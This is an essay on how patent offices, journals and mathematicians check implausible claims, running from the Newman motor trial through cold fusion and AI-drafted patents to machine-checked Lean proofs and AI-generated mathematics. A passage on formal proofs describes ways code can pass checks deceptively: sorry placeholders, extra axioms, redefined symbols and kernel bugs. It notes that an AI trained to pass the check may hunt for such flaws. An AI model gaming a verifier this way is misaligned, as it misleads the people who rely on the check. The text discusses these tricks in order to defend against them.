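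Newman sued in January 1983, and the judge appointed William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents, to evaluate the evidence. Newman had reports of tests at universities and elsewhere that seemed to show his machine producing more electricity than its batteries supplied. According to the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the office's evidence included a sworn opinion that this was impossible. Schuyler called the evidence for Newman "overwhelming" and found no factual evidence against it. Kramer (1988), in *In Re Newman*, adds that a NASA physicist who had volunteered to help the office also became convinced that the machine worked.

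Schuyler was wrong about the machine, but he had a point about the case, because the patent office had relied entirely on its prior. That prior was excellent, but the other side had presented measurements, and an institution has to find out what is wrong with measurements before rejecting them.

The judge did not accept Schuyler's conclusion and sent the application to a new examiner, who rejected it in November 1984 and ordered Newman to send working models to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. Newman refused. In October 1985 the judge ordered a test, and Newman appealed that order too. The Federal Circuit allowed the test but, as Kramer explains, would not let the laboratory take the machine apart, because that might show why it worked and the office needed to know only whether it did. The same principle would protect an inventor who got a design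 from an AI system and could not explain it.

The machine reached the laboratory on 24 January 1986. In February Newman came with 116 nine-volt batteries and started it by hand. When Robert Hebner, the physicist in charge, asked where to measure the output, Newman's lawyer advised Newman not to answer, and Newman's group left.

Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, explain why the measurement was hard. A rotating switch connected and disconnected the batteries and the coil 24 times in each turn of the magnet, so the current came in pulses. The peaks could be about ten times the effective average, and many ordinary meters misread such signals. The team therefore measured the input with two kinds of wattmeter and the output with three methods, using a resistor as the load. They checked the instruments against each other and against known signals.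 They also kept replacing the tape on the switch as sparks burned it away, because the machine was most efficient with fresh tape.

In all 77 measurements the input was larger than the output. The raw efficiencies ranged from 27% to 77%, but the method that produced the highest figure overstated efficiency by about ten percentage points, so the best true value was probably around 67%. A filter on the input side missed up to 3% of the power going in, which made the machine look slightly more efficient than it was. The team also confirmed that the batteries were supplying power and that the machine was not recharging them.

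Newman's favourable test reports probably came from meters that misread the pulses, though nobody proved this. If so, it did not matter how many people repeated the tests, because the tests all had the same fault, much as the laboratories that confirmed Benveniste's results all used the same procedure. Hebner and colleagues could rule out this fault only because they had specialised equipment and used several methods that would not all fail in the same way.

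At the trial in December 1986 Roger Hastings, a physicist who supported Newman, testified that the most important part of the machine's output was bursts of high-frequency current, which might be reviving the batteries. Newman's side called no witnesses to rebut the laboratory's results, but in cross-examining Hebner it suggested that the team had filtered these bursts out of the measured output. The judge was not persuaded, because Newman had not mentioned any such effect in the application, had not objected to the published test plan, and had never sent an observer, despite having insisted on the right to do so. The judge inferred that Newman had known the test would go badly, and in February 1988 ruled for the patent office. The Federal Circuit agreed in July 1989, and decided another appeal from Newman in October 1990.

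Nearly nine years passed between the application and the 1989 judgment. The laboratory had the machine for five months before it reported, although the judge had allowed thirty days and the office had originally asked for seven months. If the three people who wrote the report each spent half their time on the test for three months, it took roughly 800 hours. An examiner gets about twenty hours for an ordinary application, so the test took as much time as forty examinations, not counting the time of the special master, the lawyers and the judges.

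That was a lot of work to confirm what physicists were already sure of. Still, a wrongly granted patent could have done harm. Two of Newman's three witnesses had already invested in the machine. A 1955 case that Kramer cites involved people who had sold shares in a company that was supposedly about to market a fuelless motor. A patent would have made it easier to attract investors either time.

### Cold fusion and repeat applications

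The office usually relies on published evidence instead of tests. Mitchell Swartz applied in September 1991 for a patent on a process related to cold fusion, two years after the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved it. According to the Federal Circuit's *In Re Mitchell R. Swartz* (2000), the office cited several publications showing that nobody could reliably reproduce cold-fusion results. These were enough to justify doubt without a test, so the burden shifted to Swartz, whose evidence did not persuade the examiner, the Board or the court.

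Other scientists had already done the expensive work of trying to repeat the original experiments, and had failed. Once those failures were in print, the office could cite them against any similar application. Sunstein's *Patents on the Fringe* describes two applications by an inventor named Lin that went to different examiners. One examiner cited the literature against Fleischmann and Pons, and the other found no reputable evidence that cold fusion works. Lin replied that the published failures concerned a batch process, whereas Lin's ran continuously. The Board upheld both refusals.

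Swartz kept applying, and the Federal Circuit's *In re Swartz* (2002) rejected another application. Beise (2018), in *Patent case*, reports on a lawsuit over six more. Two were continuations of earlier applications and made claims identical to ones the office had already rejected. The court dismissed such claims under collateral estoppel, a rule against arguing the same point twice. IPBiz's *CAFC in In re SWARTZ* (2018) quotes the rule's conditions: the issue must be identical, the parties must actually have fought over it, the earlier judgment must have depended on it, and the loser must have had a full and fair chance to argue.

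Barring repeat claims is safer than refusing a whole subject, because somebody has examined the claim at least once. But a mistake in that first examination becomes hard to correct, and in Swartz's case the disputes still went on for more than 25 years after the first application.

### Wording that avoids the doubt

Examiners assess the plausibility of what an applicant claims, so an applicant can often avoid their doubts by claiming less. In March 2002 the office granted US patent 6,362,718 to Thomas Bearden and four colleagues for a "motionless electromagnetic generator". The main claim covers an arrangement of a permanent magnet, a magnetic core, and coils that receive pulses of current, without specifying how much power the device produces. In the description, however, the inventors say that one of their aims is a generator that needs no external power source while it runs.

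Under the office's guidelines, an examiner who doubted that aim had little to object to. The applicant needs only one credible use, and the device has one because current pulsed through one coil on a core will produce current in another, as in any transformer. Examiners should be careful not to read into a claim results that the applicant did not put there, and they may not make an applicant delete a doubtful statement from the description if the patent does not depend on it.

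Newman could have taken the same route. The Board had conceded that the motor could be built, and might have had no operability objection to a claim for the motor alone. But Newman insisted on claiming that it produced more energy than it consumed.

Rewording does not always work. In a 2004 cold-fusion case, *In Re John Dash and Patrick S. Keefe*, the applicants complained that the examiner had read "heat energy" as excess energy from cold fusion, but the court upheld the refusal. Swartz also argued that the claims covered something other than cold fusion, but had called it cold fusion throughout. The difference is that a coil on a magnet does something whether or not the inventor's theory is right, whereas a cold-fusion process without fusion is only warm metal and heavy water in a container.

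The law is defensible here because a patent on an arrangement of coils gives its owner no rights over perpetual motion, and it would be odd to refuse a patent on a working transformer because its inventor had strange beliefs. But outsiders may be misled, since an investor who sees a patent for a "generator" may not read its claims.

Careful wording can also rescue a true claim. In 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright wrote their own patent application for a flying machine, and an examiner rejected it, judging the description vague and the machine incapable of working. They hired a patent lawyer, focused the application on their method of controlling a machine in the air, and got the patent in 1906. The rejection delayed them by about three years, but they could not have amended their application if the office had refused to consider any flying machine.

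AI tools make this kind of redrafting easy. Any applicant can ask a language model to remove whatever would make an examiner suspicious and leave the rest of the invention unchanged.

### Europe and Britain

The European Patent Office reaches similar results by a different legal route. An applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. If the applicant claims the machine's function rather than just its structure, examiners also object that the invention has no industrial application, roughly the European counterpart of usefulness.

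British examiners likewise treat machines that clearly contradict established physics as incapable of industrial application. In 2008 the High Court considered how they should handle theories that are probably wrong but not certainly so. The case was brought by BlackLight Power, an American company that claimed to get energy from hydrogen atoms in a lower energy state than accepted physics allows. The judge held that an examiner who thinks a theory is probably false should then ask whether it has a reasonable prospect of turning out to be right at a full trial with expert evidence. If it does, the application should go ahead.

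The British rule gives the rare true claim a better chance than a decision on the balance of probabilities would. A theory with a 10% chance of being right would fail on the balance of probabilities but might survive in Britain. The rule also delays expensive checking until somebody has a reason to pay for it, such as a competitor who wants the patent revoked.

The US patent office granted BlackLight a patent in February 2000, then withdrew a related application it had already approved. The Federal Circuit upheld the withdrawal in 2002.

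### Applications written with AI

So far, patent offices have dealt mostly with who counts as the inventor. *The Invention Myth* (Seymore, 2025) describes the office and the courts as wrestling with the proper role of AI in invention. In 2022 the Federal Circuit ruled that an inventor must be human, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion.

In November 2025 the USPTO replaced its earlier guidance on inventions made with AI. It now treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the ordinary legal test of whether a person conceived the invention. This test could exclude some real inventions. If a model produces the whole idea and a person only confirms that it works, it is doubtful that anyone qualifies as the inventor. An applicant who discloses this may get nothing, while one who conceals it will probably get the patent. A journal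 ban on declared AI work similarly penalizes disclosure.

None of this shows an examiner whether an invention works. The office's April 2024 guidance comes closer because it covers the use of AI tools to prepare documents. Anyone who signs a document must make a reasonable check of its contents, and relying on the AI tool's accuracy is not enough. But applicants have no general duty to tell the office that they used AI to write an application, so the office can only guess how many applications are AI-written.

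The usefulness rules are probably weakest against claims that are plausible but false, which they were never meant to stop. Examiners look for conflict with known science, but an AI-written patent application for a new drug can name a compound, a disease and a sensible mechanism, contradict nothing known, and still be wrong. The USPTO does not require a specific example of the invention, and it lets applicants describe experiments that nobody has run, as long as they do not present them as done. Examiners will presume that such a claim is true, which was reasonable when a person had to know some chemistry to write the application.

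### Where the work falls as applications multiply

Different parts of this procedure fare differently on the three tests set out earlier: who bears the burden, whether a false claim can pass, and what happens to a true one.

Fees put some of the cost of examination on applicants. In 2025 a large company paid $2,000 to have an application filed, searched and examined, and inventors with low incomes and few earlier applications paid about a fifth of that. At those rates, sending in a thousand AI-written applications would be expensive. The fees also help pay examiners, so the office can hire more as applications grow, although training them takes time. But these fees do not cover the full cost of examination, and the office makes up the difference from fees that owners pay after a patent is granted. A flood of applications that deserved refusal would bring in none of those later fees, leaving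 the office short of money to examine them.

Shifting the burden of proof helps much more with implausible claims. Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications that contradict known physics. An examiner spends five hours on each, reading it and writing down a reason to doubt it. Most applicants then give up, 50 send evidence that takes twenty hours each to assess, and one gets a test like Newman's, which takes about 800 hours. The total is 5,000 + 1,000 + 800 = 6,800 hours, or about seven hours per application, compared with 800,000 hours to test them all. These numbers are made up, apart from the estimate for Newman's test, but they show why the office tests almost nothing.

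The work still grows with the number of applications, because an examiner has to read each one before the burden can shift. The office would need 68,000 hours for 10,000 such applications. Standard replies help when many applications share the same mistake, as the cold-fusion ones did, but they help less when an AI system produces a thousand different mistakes. The office also has little spare capacity. More than 800,000 applications were waiting for a first examination in early 2025, and nobody could yet say how many came from AI tools.

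A properly measured working model is extremely hard to fake, and the result doesn't depend on the applicant's reputation or writing. Documents about a working model are less reliable. Newman had university test reports and the support of a sincere physicist and eventually a former Commissioner of Patents, but his machine did not work. In practice, most applicants answer an examiner's doubts with documents, which AI can now help anyone write. If 500 of the 1,000 applicants sent plausible evidence instead of 50, assessing it would take 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, raising the total from 6,800 hours to 15,800.

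The office could ask for physical tests more often, but public laboratories could not do many tests like Hebner's. It would be better for the applicant to pay an independent laboratory to run the test under a plan the examiner had approved, so that the office had only one report to read. There would need to be some safeguard against laboratories favoring the applicants who pay them, perhaps by having the office choose the laboratory.

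True claims do fairly well under this procedure. An applicant can always respond to the examiner's doubts, amend the claims and go to court, and can usually choose the form of proof. Inventors lose out when they have a correct idea but no means of building it. AI will probably produce many more such inventors, since a model can propose a hundred unlikely devices in an afternoon without building any. They could still publish their ideas after a refusal, and someone with a workshop could try them.

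## Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can't be tested in a laboratory the way a machine can. For most of history, people had to check proofs by reading them, and sometimes they could not finish. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it.

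Hales responded by leading a project to produce a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. As with a working model, the claimant has to supply something that runs, and the result doesn't depend on the claimant's reputation or prose.

### What Lean does

The formal language that mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Users have built a shared library for it, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can cite in a new proof, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A complete theorem in Lean can be very short:

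`theorem demo : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The part before `:=` is the statement, and the part after it is the proof. The proof here is a single word, short for "reflexivity", which makes Lean work out the definitions and check that the two sides are the same. Lean defines the whole numbers by starting at zero and repeatedly taking the next number, so 2 is the number after the number after zero. It defines addition with two rules: adding zero to *n* gives *n*, and adding the number after *m* to *n* gives the number after *n* + *m*. Under these rules, 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, which is the number after the number after 2 + 0, and that is 4. Changing the 4 to a 5 adds a step to one side, so Lean rejects the theorem.

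Long proofs use more rules, such as induction, but the principle is the same. The only part of Lean that has to be right is the kernel, a fairly small program that checks a finished proof against the rules of logic. It checks a proof the same way whether a person wrote it or a language model guessed at it ten thousand times.

The work of checking depends on the proof's length and how much calculation it contains, not on how implausible the theorem is. A human referee rightly reads a proof of a famous conjecture far more suspiciously than a proof of a routine lemma, but the kernel treats both alike. Suppose a wrong claim has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a properly run check, while nearly every sound formal proof passes. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of about a million, which raises a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 99%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and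 most of the argument about machine-checked proofs is about whether it is realistic.

Until recently no institution could have demanded formal proofs, because writing them took too long. Hales's team spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that its systems had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The systems used autoformalization, in which an AI system reads an ordinary proof and translates it into Lean.

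### The OpenAI release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a batch of mathematics written by an unreleased model. Sources differ on how to count it. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports 722 preprints on 372 problems, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. The model spent an average of three hours on each result. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that it had worked on about 4,000 problems in all.

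The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, points out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a step with the wrong sign.

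Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. He counts only 290 theorems with Lean code, presumably because several papers can concern the same theorem. Somebody has to read the roughly 400 papers without Lean code. At twenty hours each, that would take 8,000 hours, most of the hypothetical academy's 10,000 hours a month. Three known errors among 400 papers is a good rate, but it excludes any errors that nobody had found.

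If the model had wrongly marked as solved 2% of the roughly 3,600 problems it did not report on, the release would have contained about 70 more false results in confident prose. Referees would have had to find them, whereas a kernel would have rejected any written as formal proofs.

### Buzzard's four questions

"Checked in Lean" can mean much less than it appears to. Buzzard wants readers to ask four questions before they believe it, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

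1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A computer can check the proof, but a person has to check the statement. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does no harm because nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is dangerous because an AI system will prove the easy one at once.

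Buzzard reports that for about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems (13%), the Lean code does not state the paper's main result, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, and some files contain only intermediate steps. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who sees "with Lean code" beside the title would naturally assume that the code proves the main result.

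Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, took more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The statement of a formal proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of those lines. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the computer accepts the proof, since wrong definitions would probably have made it fail somewhere.

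Compiling the code is mechanical, but it may need a powerful computer. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because unfamiliar code can do damage such as deleting files.

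Code can also compile without proving what it seems to prove. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and add axioms, which are statements it takes as true without proof. A careless author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. In an archived discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute accepts that an extra axiom can stand in for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but says each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust (Rute, 2025).

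A program called Comparator deals with most of these tricks. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the user gives Comparator a trusted file with the statement, a file with the submitted proof, and a list of permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones. Comparator accepts the proof only if it proves the trusted statement and uses only the permitted axioms.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous writer Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all compile. Six are deceptive: five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counts as a prime number. Automatic checks caught three of the six, two by listing the axioms and one by rerunning the kernel on the finished proof. The other three altered a definition so that familiar symbols no longer meant what a reader would expect. They passed every automatic check, including one by a second kernel,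 and only someone who read the definitions would notice the change. A trusted statement file that imports only Mathlib would solve this problem, because the submitter could not redefine anything.

### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean wrongly accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly out-of-date copy of nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, August 1, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, and whatever produced the proof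 had filled the unchecked part with something the old nanoda would accept.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bogus disproof to a few lines that proved a plain contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its author had copied that part of the design. A second checker adds little evidence if it repeats the first one's mistakes, as with the laboratories that confirmed Benveniste's results. De Moura argues that independent kernels still work, since the false proof needed different bugs in two programs and the current nanoda would have stopped it. OpenAI then helped search Lean's kernel with an AI system built to find security flaws. The search found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

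In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a second flaw, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem look checked. The developers have since patched this one too.

Bugs like these matter most for implausible claims. Someone with a true theorem can write a real proof, but a false theorem can be accepted only through a misleading statement or a flaw in the checker, and an AI system trained to pass the check may search for either. A kernel checks every theorem the same way, but a careful editor would still want more kernels to check a disproof of the Collatz conjecture than a routine lemma, and fortunately the extra checks take computing time rather than expert time.

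### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, except for some well-understood ones. Mathematicians have published thousands of results that assume the hypothesis, because it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge also proved the corresponding statement for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions, often called the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

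Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish. Alpöge also acknowledged in writing that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Almost any ordinary screen would have rejected this proof. Cranks send in supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, the text was unreadable, and the author could not have answered a referee's questions about all of it. Refereeing the prose would also have been impractical, since reading 250,000 pages at ten pages an hour would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

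The Lean community settled the question in a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted on the Lean community blog on November 21, 2026, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof were correct and went through Buzzard's questions one by one.

The statement was the easiest part because it already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written the hypothesis in Lean for Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, and experts in number theory had examined it, so Alpöge could not have written it to suit the argument. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file. The community wrote a short file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

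Several kernels then accepted the raw proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. That should have reassured anyone who remembered the Collatz episode. The checkers also worked from an exported file that could not run code, so a malicious program hidden in the 17 million lines would have had no effect.

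Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work on the university's computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on and found no errors. Some of the longest runs had not finished when the community issued its certificate, and Maier notes that Buzzard was still waiting for one of them. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

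Combined with earlier formal work, the proof also yields Robin's inequality, the equivalent statement about divisors that a ban on famous problems could miss. Comparator checks submissions of either statement in the same way.

### A proof in prose on the same day

Also on November 20, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Masullo had used no AI. Brian Conrad, a respected number theorist, had been reading the draft closely for months and giving extensive feedback, and it was "so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, but decided to publish at once and asked people to check it quickly.

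About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the proof with the help of AI models. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reports that Vakil said mathematicians could not accept the proof until these problems were resolved. Masullo may yet resolve them, as Wiles fixed the gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be very welcome.

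An editor who had received both submissions that day, and had to choose which to take seriously, would almost certainly have chosen Masullo's. It had a human author who understood it, a text that specialists could read, and an expert who had spent months on it. Editors have always relied on these signals, but here they would have led to the wrong choice. One pair of papers can't show how often this happens. Conrad's opinion, after months of reading the 940-page argument, was good evidence that the approach deserved attention, but much weaker evidence that every step was right.

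### Claims that are quick to check without Lean

Some claims don't need a formal proof because the evidence is short enough to test directly. For example, a claim that a conjecture has a counterexample, or that a large number has a factor, can include the counterexample or factor. Formal proof is most useful for claims about every number, which can't be proved by giving an example.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the clearest recent case. A polynomial map computes the coordinates of a new point from those of an old one, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting *y*². The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point. It is 1 everywhere for the first map, so that map behaves as the conjecture predicted.

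A counterexample needs a constant, nonzero determinant and two points that the map sends to the same point, and these requirements are hard to satisfy together. The map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*², *y*) sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but its determinant is 2*x*, which isn't constant, so it is not a counterexample. The counterexample found with the AI model Fable meets both requirements in three dimensions, and adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends it to every higher dimension. An editor can check it by computing nine derivatives, one determinant and two substitutions, which takes computer algebra software moments. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force.

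Claims in codebreaking can be tested in a similar way. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate to become a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* says that one researcher and a Claude model found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

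In the best case, an institution can check an attack on a signature scheme without understanding it. It creates a new key, keeps the secret half, and asks the claimant to forge a signature, which takes a fraction of a second to verify. But a real attack may need too much computation to carry out. Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits, and breaking a 128-bit key should take around 2 to the power of 128 steps. An attack that halves the strength to 64 bits would alarm the scheme's designers, but it would still take 2 to the power of 64 steps, or about 18 billion billion, which is more than a referee will run. Referees usually have to try such an attack on a scaled-down version of the scheme, see whether it speeds up as the claimant predicts, and then follow the argument that the same will happen at full size. Such an attack is only partly self-checking, but it is still much easier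 to check than a long proof.

### Does it matter that nobody understands the proof?

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and a Lean file of 17 million lines doesn't explain that. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were. A readable proof about the equations of fluid flow came first, and Alpöge's proof came last. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. A journal that exists to spread ideas could fairly decline to publish it for that reason.

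This objection is a good reason not to call the work finished, but a poor reason to doubt that the claim is true. Institutions have tended to treat correctness and understanding as one thing because a referee used to provide both at once. If a program can confirm correctness, experts can spend their time on explanation without risking months on an argument that turns out to be wrong. People started explaining the proof immediately. By November 22 Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the zeta function case, written with several AI systems. It was still far from a proof, since it rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides the argument into fourteen components and links each to the Lean code. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, makes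 claimants wait before it will pay.

But if AI systems produce a thousand correct but unreadable proofs a year, human experts will be able to understand and explain only a few, and somebody will have to choose which. That is a much better problem than having to guess which proofs are correct.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, raises a different worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not studied the proofs himself. He is right, but the same applies to nearly everything any mathematician believes because of a referee's report. Outsiders can't repeat the referee's reading, whereas dozens of strangers reran Alpöge's proof within a day.

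### What the check leaves to trust

A passing check certifies only the formal statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may prove the theorem by a different route without flagging the change. The Lean code then compiles even though the written proof may be wrong. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up. They also prove that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. The task is harder, in the technical sense, than the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general.

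Their result is about all texts, so an expert can still read one short statement and see that it says the right thing. An institution that only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't need the Lean proof to follow the written one. An institution that publishes the written proof does, because readers will learn the argument from it and reuse its steps. A journal should not print "verified in Lean" above a written proof unless the Lean proof follows it.

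The best protection against a wrong statement is for somebody other than the claimant to write it, preferably before any proof arrives. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contains statements of the seven Clay Institute prize problems. Its tests include examples that show why certain tempting ways of wording a problem are wrong. Once such a file exists, Comparator can check any number of submissions against it without a person reading them. If experts need 200 hours to get one statement right, that time stays the same whether ten proofs arrive or ten thousand. Surprisingly, claims to have solved a famous problem, which institutions have been most inclined to refuse unread, are the easiest to check in bulk.

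New theorems take more work because their statements are new too, so an expert has to read each one. Suppose the academy receives 10,000 formal proofs a month and each statement takes half an hour to read. That is 5,000 hours, half of its capacity. The academy can reduce the work by compiling everything first and reading only what compiles, but AI systems are good at producing code that compiles. At 100,000 proofs a month, it could not read every statement and would have to rank the theorems by importance.

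### Who can afford a formal proof

A journal that required formal proofs would favour people with access to powerful AI systems and large computers. Alpöge worked at the company that makes Claude. Few universities could have produced that proof, and Buzzard, who is probably better equipped than most mathematicians, had to borrow a machine just to check the proof of Fermat.

Formalizing ordinary papers is quickly getting easier. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who calls himself probably the worst student in a Lean course he took in 2025, had two joint papers in Lean within a month of starting in February 2026. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026), he estimates that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check that an AI system had formalized his papers correctly. More than a dozen people in his field have since done the same. He assumes a subscription to a leading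 AI model, which is affordable in Zurich but a large expense for a student in a poor country. His colleagues had also quickly built a library of their field's basic definitions. Someone in a field without such a library has to build one first.

Journals would therefore be wrong to require that every proof be formal. Such a rule would have excluded Wiles in 1995, and it might exclude a talented outsider with a good idea and no computer budget. It would be better to offer faster review to claimants who supply a formal proof. They could get an answer on correctness within days, whatever the theorem and whoever the author, while proofs in prose would wait for human readers as they do now. When a proof in prose looks promising, the journal could pay to have it formalized, which might cost less than the months of expert reading it replaces. A failed attempt should count only mildly against the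 author, since the AI system doing the formalizing may not have been good enough, or the proof may skip a step that every specialist knows how to fill in.

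## Claims that need an experiment or a rerun

A program can check a formal proof from the proof alone, but checking a claim about a drug, a crystal or an economy requires measuring things outside the paper. A claimant can still sometimes supply the equivalent of a working model, such as a sample of the crystal or the code behind a table of results. How much an institution can demand depends mainly on the cost of checking, which varies enormously between claims. The costs in this table are rough estimates for an ordinary paper.

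| Check | Cost per claim | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the author's code on the author's data | Hours or days by hand, minutes by machine | Wrong numbers, missing files | A bad method, invented data |
| Repeat the analysis on new data | Days if the data exist, months or years if not | Chance findings, selective reporting | A bias that affects both sets of data |
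| Repeat the experiment | Weeks or months in a laboratory | Faulty equipment, contamination, missing steps | A flaw in the shared procedure |
| Run a clinical trial | Years, and often millions of dollars | Treatments that work only in cells or animals | Rare side effects |

### Rerunning the author's code

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several leading economics journals, appointed the economist Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. Before a journal gives an article final acceptance, his team runs the author's code on the author's data and compares the output with the paper. Vilhuber (2022) reports that the team checked more than 1,000 articles in about two years. Undergraduates do almost all of the work. According to the AEA Data Editor's *impacts of aea data editing*, the team has recruited 201 of them, each of whom needs about 20 hours of training. Comparing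 two tables doesn't require an economist, so using undergraduates saves a lot of expert time.

A successful rerun is weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose 90% of correct claims and 80% of wrong ones come with code that reproduces the published numbers. Passing then multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by about 1.1, and failing doubles the odds that it is wrong. Vilhuber acknowledges that a package can be reproducible but wrong. The check mostly stops careless authors and gives later researchers something to inspect.

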